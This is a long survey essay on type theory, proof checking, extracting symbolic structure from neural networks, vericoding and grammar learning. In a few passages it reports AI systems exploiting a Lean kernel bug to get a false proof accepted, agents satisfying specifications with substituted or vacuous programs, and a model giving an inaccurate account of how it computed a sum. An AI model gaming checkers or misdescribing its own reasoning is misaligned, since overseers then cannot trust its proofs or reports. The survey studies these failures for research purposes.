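# Learning types and logical structure from data, and extracting explicit reasoning from what was learned

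## Types, proofs and statistical learning: the background

A statistical learner is any model whose parameters come from fitting to data, such as a table of word counts or a neural network with billions of parameters. Such a model can predict the next word of a sentence or the sum of two numbers, although none of its parameters is a written rule of grammar or arithmetic. In type theory and formal logic, by contrast, every rule is explicit, and a small program can check whether a piece of reasoning follows the rules. Researchers in linguistics and computer science have tried to combine the two approaches by making learners find typed or logical structure in data, and by writing out in a formal language the structure that a trained model already uses.

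### Types and judgements

A type is a label for what kind of thing an expression is and what it may combine with. An expression that has a type is a term. The number 3 has the type Nat, for natural number. The function *length*, which counts the items on a list, has the type List → Nat, because it takes a list and returns a number. The arrow builds a function type from two other types. Its main rule is that if *f* has type A → B and *a* has type A, then *f a* (*f* applied to *a*) has type B. No rule gives a type to *length 3*, since 3 is not a list, so a type checker rejects that expression before it runs.

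Logicians write facts of this kind as typing judgements:

x : List ⊢ length x : Nat

The context is to the left of the sign ⊢ and lists variables with their assumed types. An expression and its type are to the right. The line means that *length x* is a number, assuming *x* is a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) gives the general form as Γ ⊢ a : A, where Γ stands for the context.

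A dependent type is a type that mentions a value, such as "list of length n". The encyclopedia entry defines a closely related type, tuples of length n, by recursion. For any type A, the type of tuples of length 0 is 1, which has a single element, and a tuple of length n + 1 is a pair of one A and a tuple of length n. The type A³ therefore unfolds to A × (A × (A × 1)). A programmer can use such types to write a function that returns the first item of a tuple and accepts only tuples of length n + 1. The type checker then rejects any call that might pass it an empty tuple.

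Dependent types make checking harder because the checker has to compute. To accept a tuple of length 1 + 2 where a function requires length 3, the checker must first do the sum. A separate rule then allows it to replace a type with another that computes to the same result. In the system the entry describes, which the logician Per Martin-Löf developed from the early 1970s onward, every program terminates, so these computations always finish.

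### Proofs as programs

The Curry–Howard correspondence matches propositions with types and proofs with programs. The three-line proof of B from the assumptions "A" and "A implies B" is enough to illustrate it.

| Line | As a derivation | As a program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (assumption) | x : A |
| 2 | A → B (assumption) | f : A → B |
| 3 | B (from 1 and 2) | f x : B |

The middle column is modus ponens, and the right-hand column is the rule for applying a function. Deleting the terms *x*, *f* and *f x* from the right-hand column leaves the middle column. Written as a single judgement, the proof is x : A, f : A → B ⊢ f x : B. The assumptions in the context are the inputs the program still needs.

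Wadler (2015), in *Propositions as Types*, traces the correspondence between propositions and types to Haskell Curry in 1934 and to a manuscript that William Howard circulated in 1969. Howard matched the rules for proofs with those for programs, and also pointed out that simplifying a proof corresponds to running a program. Wadler's example is the proof that "B and A" implies "A and B", which as a program takes a pair and swaps its two halves. Someone who already has a proof of B and a proof of A could pair them in that order and apply the swap to prove "A and B", but it would be more direct to pair them in the opposite order. Removing this detour from the proof takes the same steps as evaluating the program on that pair.

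Dependent types extend the correspondence to statements with "for all" and "there exists". The predicate "x is prime" becomes a type Prime(x), whose terms are proofs that x is prime. The claim that for every number m there is a larger prime becomes the type of functions that take m and return a number n together with proofs that m < n and that n is prime. A proof of this claim in this system is therefore a program that takes a number and finds a larger prime.

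A proof by induction becomes a recursive function, and the recursive calls are the induction hypotheses. *Learning Structure-Aware Representations of Dependent Types* (Kogkalidis, Melkonian and Bernardy, 2024) uses the commutativity of addition, m + n = n + m, as its running example in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The proof is a function of m and n with four clauses. When both numbers are zero, the two sides are the same expression. When only one is zero, the function calls itself with the other number reduced by one. When neither is zero, it uses a lemma about adding one and then calls itself.

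Researchers disagree about how much working proof assistants owe to this scheme. Kogkalidis and colleagues describe the leading ones as checkers of programs against types. Paulson (2023), in *Propositions as types*, objects that proof assistants take much from the idea but do not really use it. Paulson's reason is proof irrelevance, the convention that any two proofs of the same proposition count as identical, which erases the structure of the constructions that the correspondence was meant to capture. This loses nothing for a mathematician who only wants to know that a theorem holds, but it might lose a good deal for someone studying how a trained model reaches its output. Two programs of the same type can reach the same output by different routes, and the route may be what that person wants to identify.

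### What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker takes a term and a type and determines whether the term has that type. It works through the term piece by piece, applies the rule that fits each piece, and compares the resulting type with the stated one. Since the term and the type are its only inputs, the result is the same whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof.

In Martin-Löf's theory, an algorithm can always decide whether a given term has a given type, and so whether a proof is correct, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a type has any term, and so whether a proposition is provable. A statistical learner can therefore help search for a proof and leave the checking to the algorithm. Kogkalidis and colleagues train a network on premise selection, the task of picking out the available lemmas that are likely to help with a goal. A poor suggestion from the network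 wastes time, but it cannot make the checker accept a false theorem.

Trust then depends on the checker, so designers try to keep it small. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains the de Bruijn criterion, a standard from the early days of the field that a system meets if a small program can check its proofs independently. The program reads the proof object, a low-level construction spelled out in the rules of the logic, rather than the script of high-level commands that the user typed. The proof object may run to megabytes without making the checker more complicated.

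A proof checker's verdict has two limits. First, according to the language reference of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the system can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". If a person or a language model has mistranslated the informal claim, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslation. Second, checkers are software and can have bugs. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) describe a bug in the kernel, the core program that checks proofs, that let a malicious program obtain a proof of False and hence of any theorem. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, the bug had already led the kernel to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeating a simple operation on whole numbers. The same files also passed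 a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda.

The postmortem calls this an implementation bug and reports no hole in Lean's theory, and ordinary use of Lean would not have triggered it. But the bug shows that a proof's authorship is irrelevant only when the checker is correct. If the checker has a flaw, an author that tries a very large number of ways to get a proof accepted is more likely to hit it. Lean's reference therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category and recommends checking them with several independent kernels.

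### Statistical learners and the distributional hypothesis

Most statistical work on language relies on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts in which a word occurs indicate its meaning. *The calculus of language* (Gastaldi and Pellissier, 2021) illustrates this with substitution. A speaker can replace *boy* in a sentence with *girl* or *man*, or even *sky* or *sadness*, and still have a sentence, but replacing it with *the*, *have* or *from* makes the sentence ungrammatical. A learner with no knowledge of English could infer this difference from enough text, because *boy* shares many contexts with *girl* but few with *from*.

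The simplest learner of this kind is a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, where each cell records how often the two occur together. Each row is a vector, and words with similar distributions have vectors that lie close together. A neural network instead starts with random vectors and adjusts them until it predicts words well from their neighbours.

The two methods turn out to be closely related. Gastaldi and Pellissier recount a result of Levy and Goldberg from 2014 about Skip-gram, one of the most successful early networks for producing word vectors. Its training amounted to factorising a table, that is, approximating one very large table by the product of two smaller ones. The entries of the large table are, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of a word w and a context c:

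PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) · p(c)) ]

This quantity is positive when the word and the context occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative when they do so less often. Nobody had programmed Skip-gram to compute it, and finding it took a mathematical analysis of the training objective, because nobody could have read it off the trained numbers. A learner's knowledge is implicit in the sense that it affects every prediction but is not written explicitly anywhere in the model. Gastaldi and Pellissier caution that researchers would have to establish any such formal link afresh for the much larger networks that came later.

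Word vectors are not types either. A type determines which combinations the grammar permits, while a short distance between *boy* and *girl* indicates only a degree of similarity.

### Induction and extraction

The work has two parts, induction and extraction. Induction finds typed or logical structure that accounts for the data. Extraction writes out, in a formal language, the structure that a trained model uses. Either can fail independently of the other. An induced grammar may be wrong even if it fits every sentence in a corpus, and an extracted rule may be correct arithmetic but misdescribe the network it came from.

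Some researchers try to derive types from counts. Gastaldi and Pellissier propose defining types by which expressions combine successfully with each other, using a relation from logic called orthogonality. The Lambek calculus, a logic of word order, is one candidate language for expressing these types. Other researchers search through typed programs or logical theories for one that reproduces a set of examples. Types help because the search can discard ill-typed candidates without running them. The resulting program or theory is already explicit, so this approach is almost entirely induction, with little extraction needed.

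Extraction starts with a trained network, where the induction is already done, and recovers rules, an automaton or a program from the parameters and activations. Another method uses the intermediate steps that language models often write out before they answer, known as chain of thought. A translator can turn these steps into formal ones for a checker to verify. This text is by far the easiest material to obtain, but it may not accurately describe the model that produced it.

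### Valid and faithful

A piece of reasoning is valid if each step follows by the stated rules, which a proof checker can verify from the reasoning alone. An extracted structure is faithful if it computes what the model computes, in the same way. Establishing faithfulness therefore requires examining the model as well as the extracted text.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two computations running in parallel, one producing a rough estimate of the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly. Together these determine the answer, because only one number within a few units of the estimate has the right last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is valid and gives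 the right answer, but it is not what the researchers found happening inside the model. They suggest this is because the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

Comparing outputs would not have exposed the mismatch, because both methods give 95. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many tests of explanations rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The addition example contradicts one direction of this assumption, since different processes gave the same answer. An extracted program may therefore work differently from the model even if it matches all of the model's outputs, though any disagreement in outputs shows that it is unfaithful.

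The distinction between validity and faithfulness is easy to lose when reasoning steps are typed. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, has a language model write arithmetic steps in a fixed format, such as an addition step that takes two numbers and returns a third, and then checks their types. Perrier calls a successful conversion into a well-typed proof a strong certificate of "computational faithfulness". The procedure checks that the written steps fit together and lead from the premises to the answer. This is useful evidence of validity, but not of faithfulness, since the carrying explanation for 36 + 59 would pass the same kind of check.

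Showing that a model's written reasoning is faithful requires some test of the model, most commonly an intervention. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies small models that receive an expression, write an intermediate step and then write a solution. A fully correct chain could reflect either step-by-step reasoning or an explanation produced after the fact, so the paper also considers intermediate steps that do not match the original expression. A model that reasons through the written step will give the solution that follows from the altered step, while a model that skips it will still solve the original expression. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly requires the prompt to influence the answer only through the written reasoning.

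Researchers disagree on whether mistaken reasoning can be faithful. The study of small models classes every chain with a wrong step or a wrong solution as unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) allows that a model can reason incorrectly, in which case an accurate account of its reasoning will contain the error. The second usage is more helpful for extraction, where a person may want the rules in order to find out what is wrong with them. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar definition by Camburu, which treats the correct argument for a task as independent of how any model decides. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association, across datasets and models, between how unfaithful a chain of thought was and whether its answer was correct, although less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty. A high benchmark score is therefore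 poor evidence that the reasoning printed above an answer produced it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection either, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful account of the reasons. They also doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can be faithful on every input, since a simpler explanation leaves information out. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

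## What the extracted structure is meant to be used for

How exact an extracted structure has to be depends on its use. Engineers who plan to replace a network with the extracted program need that program to be correct, but may not care whether the network worked the same way. Psychologists who model human thought need a structure that reproduces people's mistakes as well as their successes. Scientists who hope to learn something new from a network need a result that a person can read, so ten million lines of correct code might not help them.

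### Replacing the network with verified code

The most ambitious use is the safety plan in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), under which every deployed artificial general intelligence (AGI) would consist of proof-carrying code. This is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and block any program without one. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are far too messy for such proofs, so the deployed software would generally not be a neural network.

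Neural networks would still do the learning. A network's error changes smoothly with its parameters, so training can improve them step by step by following the gradient. A search through Python programs has no gradient, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the black box "helps for learning, not for execution". Once trained, a network is just one massively parallel way of running a computation, and they expect conventional software to replicate what it does without losing performance. That assumes the network's knowledge fits into a conventional program of manageable size, which may not be true of everything a network learns.

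They describe two ways to obtain the code. A language model could write it directly, much as a physicist writes down how objects fall, or a second AI with access to every weight and activation could study the trained network and translate what it finds. *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk by Tegmark (2023), gave a toy example of the second approach, in which an automated tool turned a network trained on binary addition into Python code that the researchers then proved correct for all numbers.

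In the addition case, the extracted program doesn't need to be faithful to the network, because the specification covers every input and any program proven to meet it adds correctly. Most of what people want from networks is harder to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of tasks where machine learning beats hand-written code include translation and chatbots, and nobody has a formal specification of a good translation. One could prove that a translation program never opens a network connection, but checking that it still translates well would require comparing it with the original neural network or with human translators. For such tasks, extraction therefore has to preserve the network's skill, while the proof covers whatever safety properties someone has managed to specify.

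The plan also does not address the risks of training. Training a network means running it, so hardware that accepted only verified code could not train one unless someone first proved that nothing harmful could get out of the training run.

### How far vericoding has come

Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, describes the plan as "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Tegmark also conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. He says that cats can't code, people can write a modest fraction of what they know in Python, and a system near superintelligence might export far more.

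In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro drew a more worrying lesson from the same comparison. If humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, an AI may need to reach AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. So the conjecture could be true and still not help in time. Tegmark gives no measurement of it. Testing it would require extracting code from networks of increasing ability and recording how much of each network's skill the code kept.

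The success rates in the 2025 talk instead measure whether a language model can write a verified program when given the specification. They come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to write them out. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The percentages Tegmark quotes count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and the best single model did noticeably worse.

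| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

These figures are now out of date, at least for proofs about short programs. VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, appeared in May 2026. Given the specification and the code, GPT-5.5, the best model the benchmark's creators tested, produced an accepted proof on the first attempt for 13.95% of the problems. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had translated all the problems into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The two results are not directly comparable, because Opus worked in Lean and could revise its proofs. But under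 the benchmark's own Verus protocol, Opus also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

Writing the program along with the proof is harder, because the choice of program determines what the proof will need. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest number in a list. A program that compares the first number with the maximum of the rest has a proof with the same two parts. A program that moves along the list carrying a running maximum computes the same answer, but its proof needs a more general lemma about every possible starting value, which nothing in the specification suggests. Li and colleagues had models plan the program and proof together. Their best solve rates in Lean were 77% on Verina, a set of textbook-style tasks, 48% on a set of classical algorithms and 22% on tasks drawn from real software libraries.

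Whole repositories are even harder. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the strongest agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of 43 repositories. Its failures clustered where many proofs depended on an invariant it had not found. Both teams tested models older than the one that solved VeriContest, so their figures probably understate what is possible now.

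For extraction, the totals in the *Vero* results matter less than five cases in which an agent replaced a reference algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. Li and colleagues guarded against this by adding instructions about the expected strategy or running time, since agents could otherwise satisfy some specifications with exponential-time programs. For ordinary software, a slower program may be acceptable if it comes with a proof. But if the aim was to recover an algorithm that a network had discovered, the substitution loses that algorithm, and a checker will still accept the result.

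A program can also be "verified" without any check that its output is correct. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, the clause that states what the output must satisfy. Without one, Dafny checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answer was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. The researchers' own pipeline always required such a reference, but 11% and 15% of its verified programs on two Rust benchmarks still failed hidden tests. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their successes by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated.

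So the specification is becoming the weak point. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification from the plain description 48% of the time, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't raise that rate.

Work has begun on verifying widely used software written by people. The Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes Signal Shot as a public project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust implementation. It runs the project jointly with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation. Success would show that important software can be verified, but not whether anyone can extract comparable software from a trained network.

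### A world-model that people can read

Some alignment researchers want a symbolic model of the world that has no goals of its own and that people could study to learn new science. The model would have to contain knowledge that people lack, in a form they could follow. Satisfying a checker on a list of specified properties, which is all verified code has to do, would not be enough.

Compression is the reason to expect a readable result. Suppose we search for the shortest program that reproduces a very large and varied body of data, in a language people already read, such as Python. Repeating a fact makes a program longer, so whatever many observations have in common has to go into a shared definition. The result should be a hierarchy of concepts, each fairly simple given the ones below it.

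Python may be a poor language for describing the universe, and the search might do better by inventing its own. It would then have to define the new language in Python and count the cost:

length in Python ≤ length in the new language + length of its definition

The definition could in principle be a neural network, but every parameter would add to its length. Supporters expect the shortest definition to build up from Python in small steps, so that a person could start from the familiar terms and work towards the unfamiliar ones.

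The inequality gives less support than it might seem to, because the search counts the length of a definition only once. With enough data, even a huge, unreadable definition would reduce the total length if it slightly shortened the description of every item. The argument therefore also depends on the world's large-scale regularities breaking down into simple layers. A readable language doesn't guarantee readable programs either. Some short Python programs are very hard to understand, sometimes because they are so short.

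Only the output of this approach has to be symbolic. None of its supporters proposes searching by symbolic methods, which neural networks overtook long ago. Symbolic structures are hard to search because small changes have erratic effects, and repairs that make the search smoother tend to turn the method into something like a neural network. How to produce the symbolic output is largely an open problem. The best-developed part of the work concerns learning a high-level variable, such as a cell, from many samples of its low-level parts. The problems of recognising a familiar structure in an unfamiliar form and of dividing raw data into samples that share a structure had no formal statement when supporters set out the agenda in 2025.

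Supporters cite the human mind as proof that such a model can exist. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, yet they understand a body through its organs and cells, or a large codebase through its functions. Critics answer that people cannot read most of their own world-models. Native speakers follow grammar rules they cannot state, and experienced researchers judge which problems are worth trying in ways they cannot write down. Supporters reply that any concept a person can name and reason with, such as a cat or a tree, is a readable variable, and that all of science consists of such concepts.

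The critics' argument is stronger. Science is collective, and an idea had to be communicable to become part of it, so the readability of science is poor evidence about the steps in any one scientist's thinking. People's readable knowledge is still valuable, but the readable part of a learned model may not be strong enough to compete with an ordinary network. The same doubt applies to Tegmark's conjecture, which also starts from the fraction of their knowledge that people can communicate.

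### A model of how people think

Sosa and Ullman (2022), in *Type theory in human-like learning and inference*, want types for a different reason. If someone asks what you would like to eat, you name a food, and "after 4pm" never occurs to you, even as an unlikely option. Sosa and Ullman start from the view that learning resembles program synthesis, the search for a program that accounts for what the learner has observed. The space of programs is infinite, and they suggest that people make the search manageable by first inferring the type of the answer and then considering only programs of that type.

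Their example is a learner that is given the inputs 1 and 2 with the output 3, then 3 and 4 with 7. If it infers an addition program together with its type, it can reject "3 + dog" without computing anything. To find inputs that give 7, it searches only among numbers. It can also determine that 4242 + 523525 will be a number before computing the sum.

Three observations motivate the proposal. The first is that people and animals are constrained in what they learn. In a 1966 experiment by Garcia and Koelling, rats drank either sweet water or water accompanied by a loud noise and a bright light, and then received either an electric shock or radiation that made them ill. The rats that became ill later avoided the sweet water but not the noisy, bright water, and the shocked rats did the reverse. Sosa and Ullman interpret this as a kind of typing, in which a taste can explain nausea but a noise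 cannot. Similarly, people inventing a name for a pub suggest ones like "The Purple Duke" and do not seem to consider whole sentences, even grammatical ones.

Sosa and Ullman also observe that people distinguish the improbable from the impossible. An alligator under the bed is improbable, but both children and adults judge eating lightning for dinner to be impossible. A purely probabilistic model would give eating lightning a probability of zero or nearly zero. On their account, the event has no probability because no well-typed program describes it.

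The third is that people can reason at different levels of detail. They can tell that a ball will not pass through a brick wall without knowing the ball's colour or weight. Sosa and Ullman compare this to running a program on types instead of values. For example, addition applied to the type Number returns Number, and the learner can use that result in further reasoning.

None of this requires types, since the rats may have had strong but graded expectations about what causes illness. Young children also classed improbable events as impossible more often than adults did, which suggests that experience moves the boundary between the two, so the types would have to be partly learned. Sosa and Ullman call the proposal speculative and say it still needs a formal type theory for some real domain, such as intuitive physics, and an experiment showing that people use it. Methods like Gastaldi and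 Pellissier's, which derive types from word distributions, might supply candidate types for language. The test of an extracted type system would then be whether it predicts what people find sensible or absurd, including where they are wrong, because a system that corrected their errors would be a worse model of them.

### Whether symbols make anything clearer

All of these proposals assume that a symbolic structure is easier to understand, or at least to check, than a network. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, rejects the claim that it is easier to understand. Wentworth's example is a causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Much of the diagram's clarity comes from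 its English labels. Without them, it shows only that x₁ influences x₂ and x₃, which both influence x₄, which influences x₅. Nothing in the diagram makes the variable called "rain" track actual rain, and a researcher could attach the same word to a neuron.

Someone who builds such a diagram by hand knows what its variables stand for, but this does not help much because hand-built models cannot do what trained networks do. When a learning process generates the symbolic model, its labels need checking too, and the model differs from a network only in degree.

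A program's structure carries information even without labels. Someone who finds a loop over binary digits with a carry can recognise addition whatever the variables are called. Modellers can also restrict the learner to meaningful building blocks, such as pen strokes in a model of handwriting, although nobody has shown that this scales to a model of the whole world. Researchers don't need to interpret any variable names to test whether an extracted program matches the network's outputs.

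The objection therefore matters more for some uses than for others. It is most serious for a readable world-model, whose purpose is to let people understand the variables. It mostly doesn't matter for verified code, since a proof about inputs and outputs holds even if every variable inside has a misleading name. But it still applies to the specification, whose terms have to mean what people think they mean.

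A specification for a dog detector that takes 1024 by 1024 colour images would have to define a function of 3,145,728 numbers that gives the probability that a person would call the content a dog. Nobody knows how to write that function down. The best available method is to train a classifier and accept whatever function it computes. The classifier is then its own specification, so it meets that specification trivially. An extracted program for a concept like this can be checked only against the classifier or against people's judgements, so faithfulness matters again even for engineers who want only working code.

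Defenders of verified code reply that useful safety properties can be much coarser. Programmers already know how to specify that software never reads outside its own memory and never loops forever, and biohazard laboratories follow written rules that could become digital checks. Such properties are a reasonable place to start, and they cover some of what Tegmark and Omohundro want, such as computers that nobody can access without valid credentials. But they also want biochemical design software that produces only designs that are provably safe for humans, and "safe for humans" is at least as hard to define as "dog".

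## Choosing the formal language

To write out what a learner has found, one must first choose a notation. A richer notation can express more, but it gives the search more candidates, and more of them will fit any given set of data.

Finite automata are the simplest option. An automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol, so it cannot keep count of open brackets when there is no limit on how deeply they nest. Horn clauses are if-then rules about objects and relations, such as "X is an ancestor of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is an ancestor of Z". Simply typed lambda terms are programs that define and apply functions, with types such as List → Nat. Dependent type theory also allows types that mention values. A categorial grammar gives each word one or more types, which determine how the word combines with its neighbours. A probabilistic program makes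 random choices as it runs, so each possible output has a probability. Researchers who study transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also use the RASP languages, whose instructions correspond to transformer operations.

| Language | What it can express | Checking | Learning from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Patterns that need a fixed amount of memory | One step per symbol | Impossible in general from positive examples alone; efficient with queries or a well-chosen labelled sample |
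| Horn clauses | Relations between objects, including recursive ones | Decidable without function symbols, undecidable in general | Usually a search for rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones |
| Simply typed lambda terms | Terminating programs, including functions that take other functions | Type checking is decidable and fast | Usually a search from input–output examples, with types to prune it; many terms fit a few examples |
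| Basic categorial grammars | Context-free languages | Decidable in polynomial time | Possible with a fixed limit on types per word; fast with one type per word and structured examples |
| Lambek grammars | The same sets of strings, with richer structures | Decidable, but NP-complete in general | With one type per word, possible from proof structures but not from plain strings |
| Dependent type theory | Programs together with theorems about them | Checking a proof is decidable but may need long computations; finding one is undecidable | Networks can learn from proof libraries which lemmas to try |
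| Probabilistic programs | Random processes | Running one is simple, but exact probabilities are often intractable | Frequencies count as evidence; the search covers a huge space of programs |

### What makes the search hard

Even finite automata can be hard to learn. *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (2025) distinguishes active learning, where the learner can make queries, from passive learning, where it has only a fixed set of labelled strings. The standard active algorithm, L*, uses queries to check whether particular strings belong to the target language and whether its current automaton is correct. The standard passive algorithm, RPNI, takes polynomial time to find an automaton that agrees with all the labels.

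An automaton can agree with every label in the data and still be wrong. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) describes a sample that guarantees the right answer. It contains a string that reaches each state, the one-letter extensions of those strings, and further strings that distinguish each pair of states. Someone who already knows the automaton can assemble such a sample, but ordinary data may lack part of it. The learner might then look for the smallest automaton that fits the data. That problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is efficient in every case. In *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String*, Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) proved that the problem remains NP-complete even when the data consist only of one string's prefixes.

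More informative data do not always make it practical to find the smallest automaton. Suppose that each example comes with labels giving, after every symbol, whether the string so far is complete and which symbols could come next. These labels contain enough information to determine the smallest automaton. However, *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) proves that finding it is computationally hard, correcting a 2023 workshop paper's claim that a learner could do so in polynomial time.

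Notations that can express the same things may still differ in how hard they are to learn. Regular expressions, the search patterns familiar from text editors, describe exactly the same sets of strings as automata. Automata can be learned efficiently if the learner can ask whether any given string belongs to the set, but *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) proves that regular expressions remain hard to learn even then. This is because a short regular expression may correspond to an enormous automaton, so a method that is efficient relative to the size of the automaton can be far too slow relative to the length of the expression.

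The search is even larger in dependent type theory. To fill one gap in an Agda proof, a program must choose among all the lemmas in scope and the ways of combining them. Kogkalidis and colleagues consider purely symbolic search through these possibilities generally infeasible.

### Gold's theorem

Even with unlimited time, a learner needs data that distinguish the right candidate from the wrong ones. In learning theory, a language is a set of strings. In 1967 Mark Gold asked when examples of a language are enough to identify it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes Gold's model as a game. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one and shows its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language the opponent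 picked. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

The learner receives only strings from the language, cannot make queries and gets no feedback. But it has unlimited time and does not have to detect when it has succeeded.

According to Gold's theorem, as *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) states it, no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The regular languages (those that finite automata recognise) form such a class, as do the context-free languages, which allow unlimited nesting.

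An alphabet with a single letter is enough to show why. The opponent shows the string *a* repeatedly until the learner guesses the language {a}, which it must eventually do because {a} might be the answer. The opponent then adds *aa* and waits for the guess {a, aa}, then adds *aaa*, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails on that finite language. Otherwise, the opponent eventually shows every string of *a*'s, and the learner guesses a wrong, finite language infinitely often.

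Negative examples would remove this difficulty. A learner that saw every string, labelled as inside or outside the language, could guess the first candidate on its list that agreed with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the right one would eventually conflict with a label. With only positive examples, a candidate that contains the whole language plus extra strings never conflicts with the data.

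In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages are learnable despite the theorem. Each language in the class needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no proper subset in the class contains in full (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025, *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*). Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can safely guess that language. The language of all strings of *a*'s has no tell-tale when every finite language is also a candidate.

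Even a learner that succeeds may be unable to know how much data it needs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with only two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. The learner can guess "even length" until an odd-length string appears, and it will be right in the limit. But no fixed number of even-length strings can rule out a later odd-length one.

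Treating text as random samples is more realistic than treating it as the choices of a hostile opponent, but it avoids the theorem only with a further assumption. Charikar and colleagues report that if the examples are independent draws from an unknown distribution over the target language, a class that is not identifiable in Gold's game still has no learner whose chance of error reliably shrinks to zero. A probabilistic program adds an assumption about how often each string should occur. If the "all strings" candidate gives odd-length strings a probability of one half, twenty even-length strings in a row have a probability of about one in a million under it. Absent strings then count as evidence, though the conclusion is only as good as the assumed frequencies.

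Producing new strings is much easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner in Gold's game can eventually produce new, correct strings indefinitely. It may do this by restricting its output to a smaller and smaller part of the language. A statistical learner's fluent output is therefore weak evidence that it has identified an extractable grammar.

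### Categorial grammars and the Lambek calculus

One response to Gold's theorem is to restrict the class of candidate grammars, and categorial grammars make this easy. Their combination rules are the same for every language, so a learner only has to find the lexicon, the list of words with their types. Limiting the number of types per word therefore restricts the class.

The types are function types with a direction. An expression of type A\B combines with an A on its left to form a B, and one of type B/A combines with an A on its right to form a B. If *Mary* has type np, for noun phrase, and *sleeps* has type np\s, then *Mary sleeps* has type s, for sentence. A transitive verb such as *sees* has type (np\s)/np, since it needs first an object on its right and then a subject on its left. Basic categorial grammars, or AB grammars, have only these two rules for combining expressions.

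Joachim Lambek's 1958 calculus adds two more rules, which let a proof assume a missing word and remove it later. In "the dog that Mary sees", the words *Mary sees* would form a sentence if a noun phrase followed them. The calculus therefore gives them the type s/np, a sentence that lacks a noun phrase on its right, and the word *that* can have a type that takes an s/np as its argument. The two basic rules alone cannot derive s/np from the types of *Mary* and *sees*.

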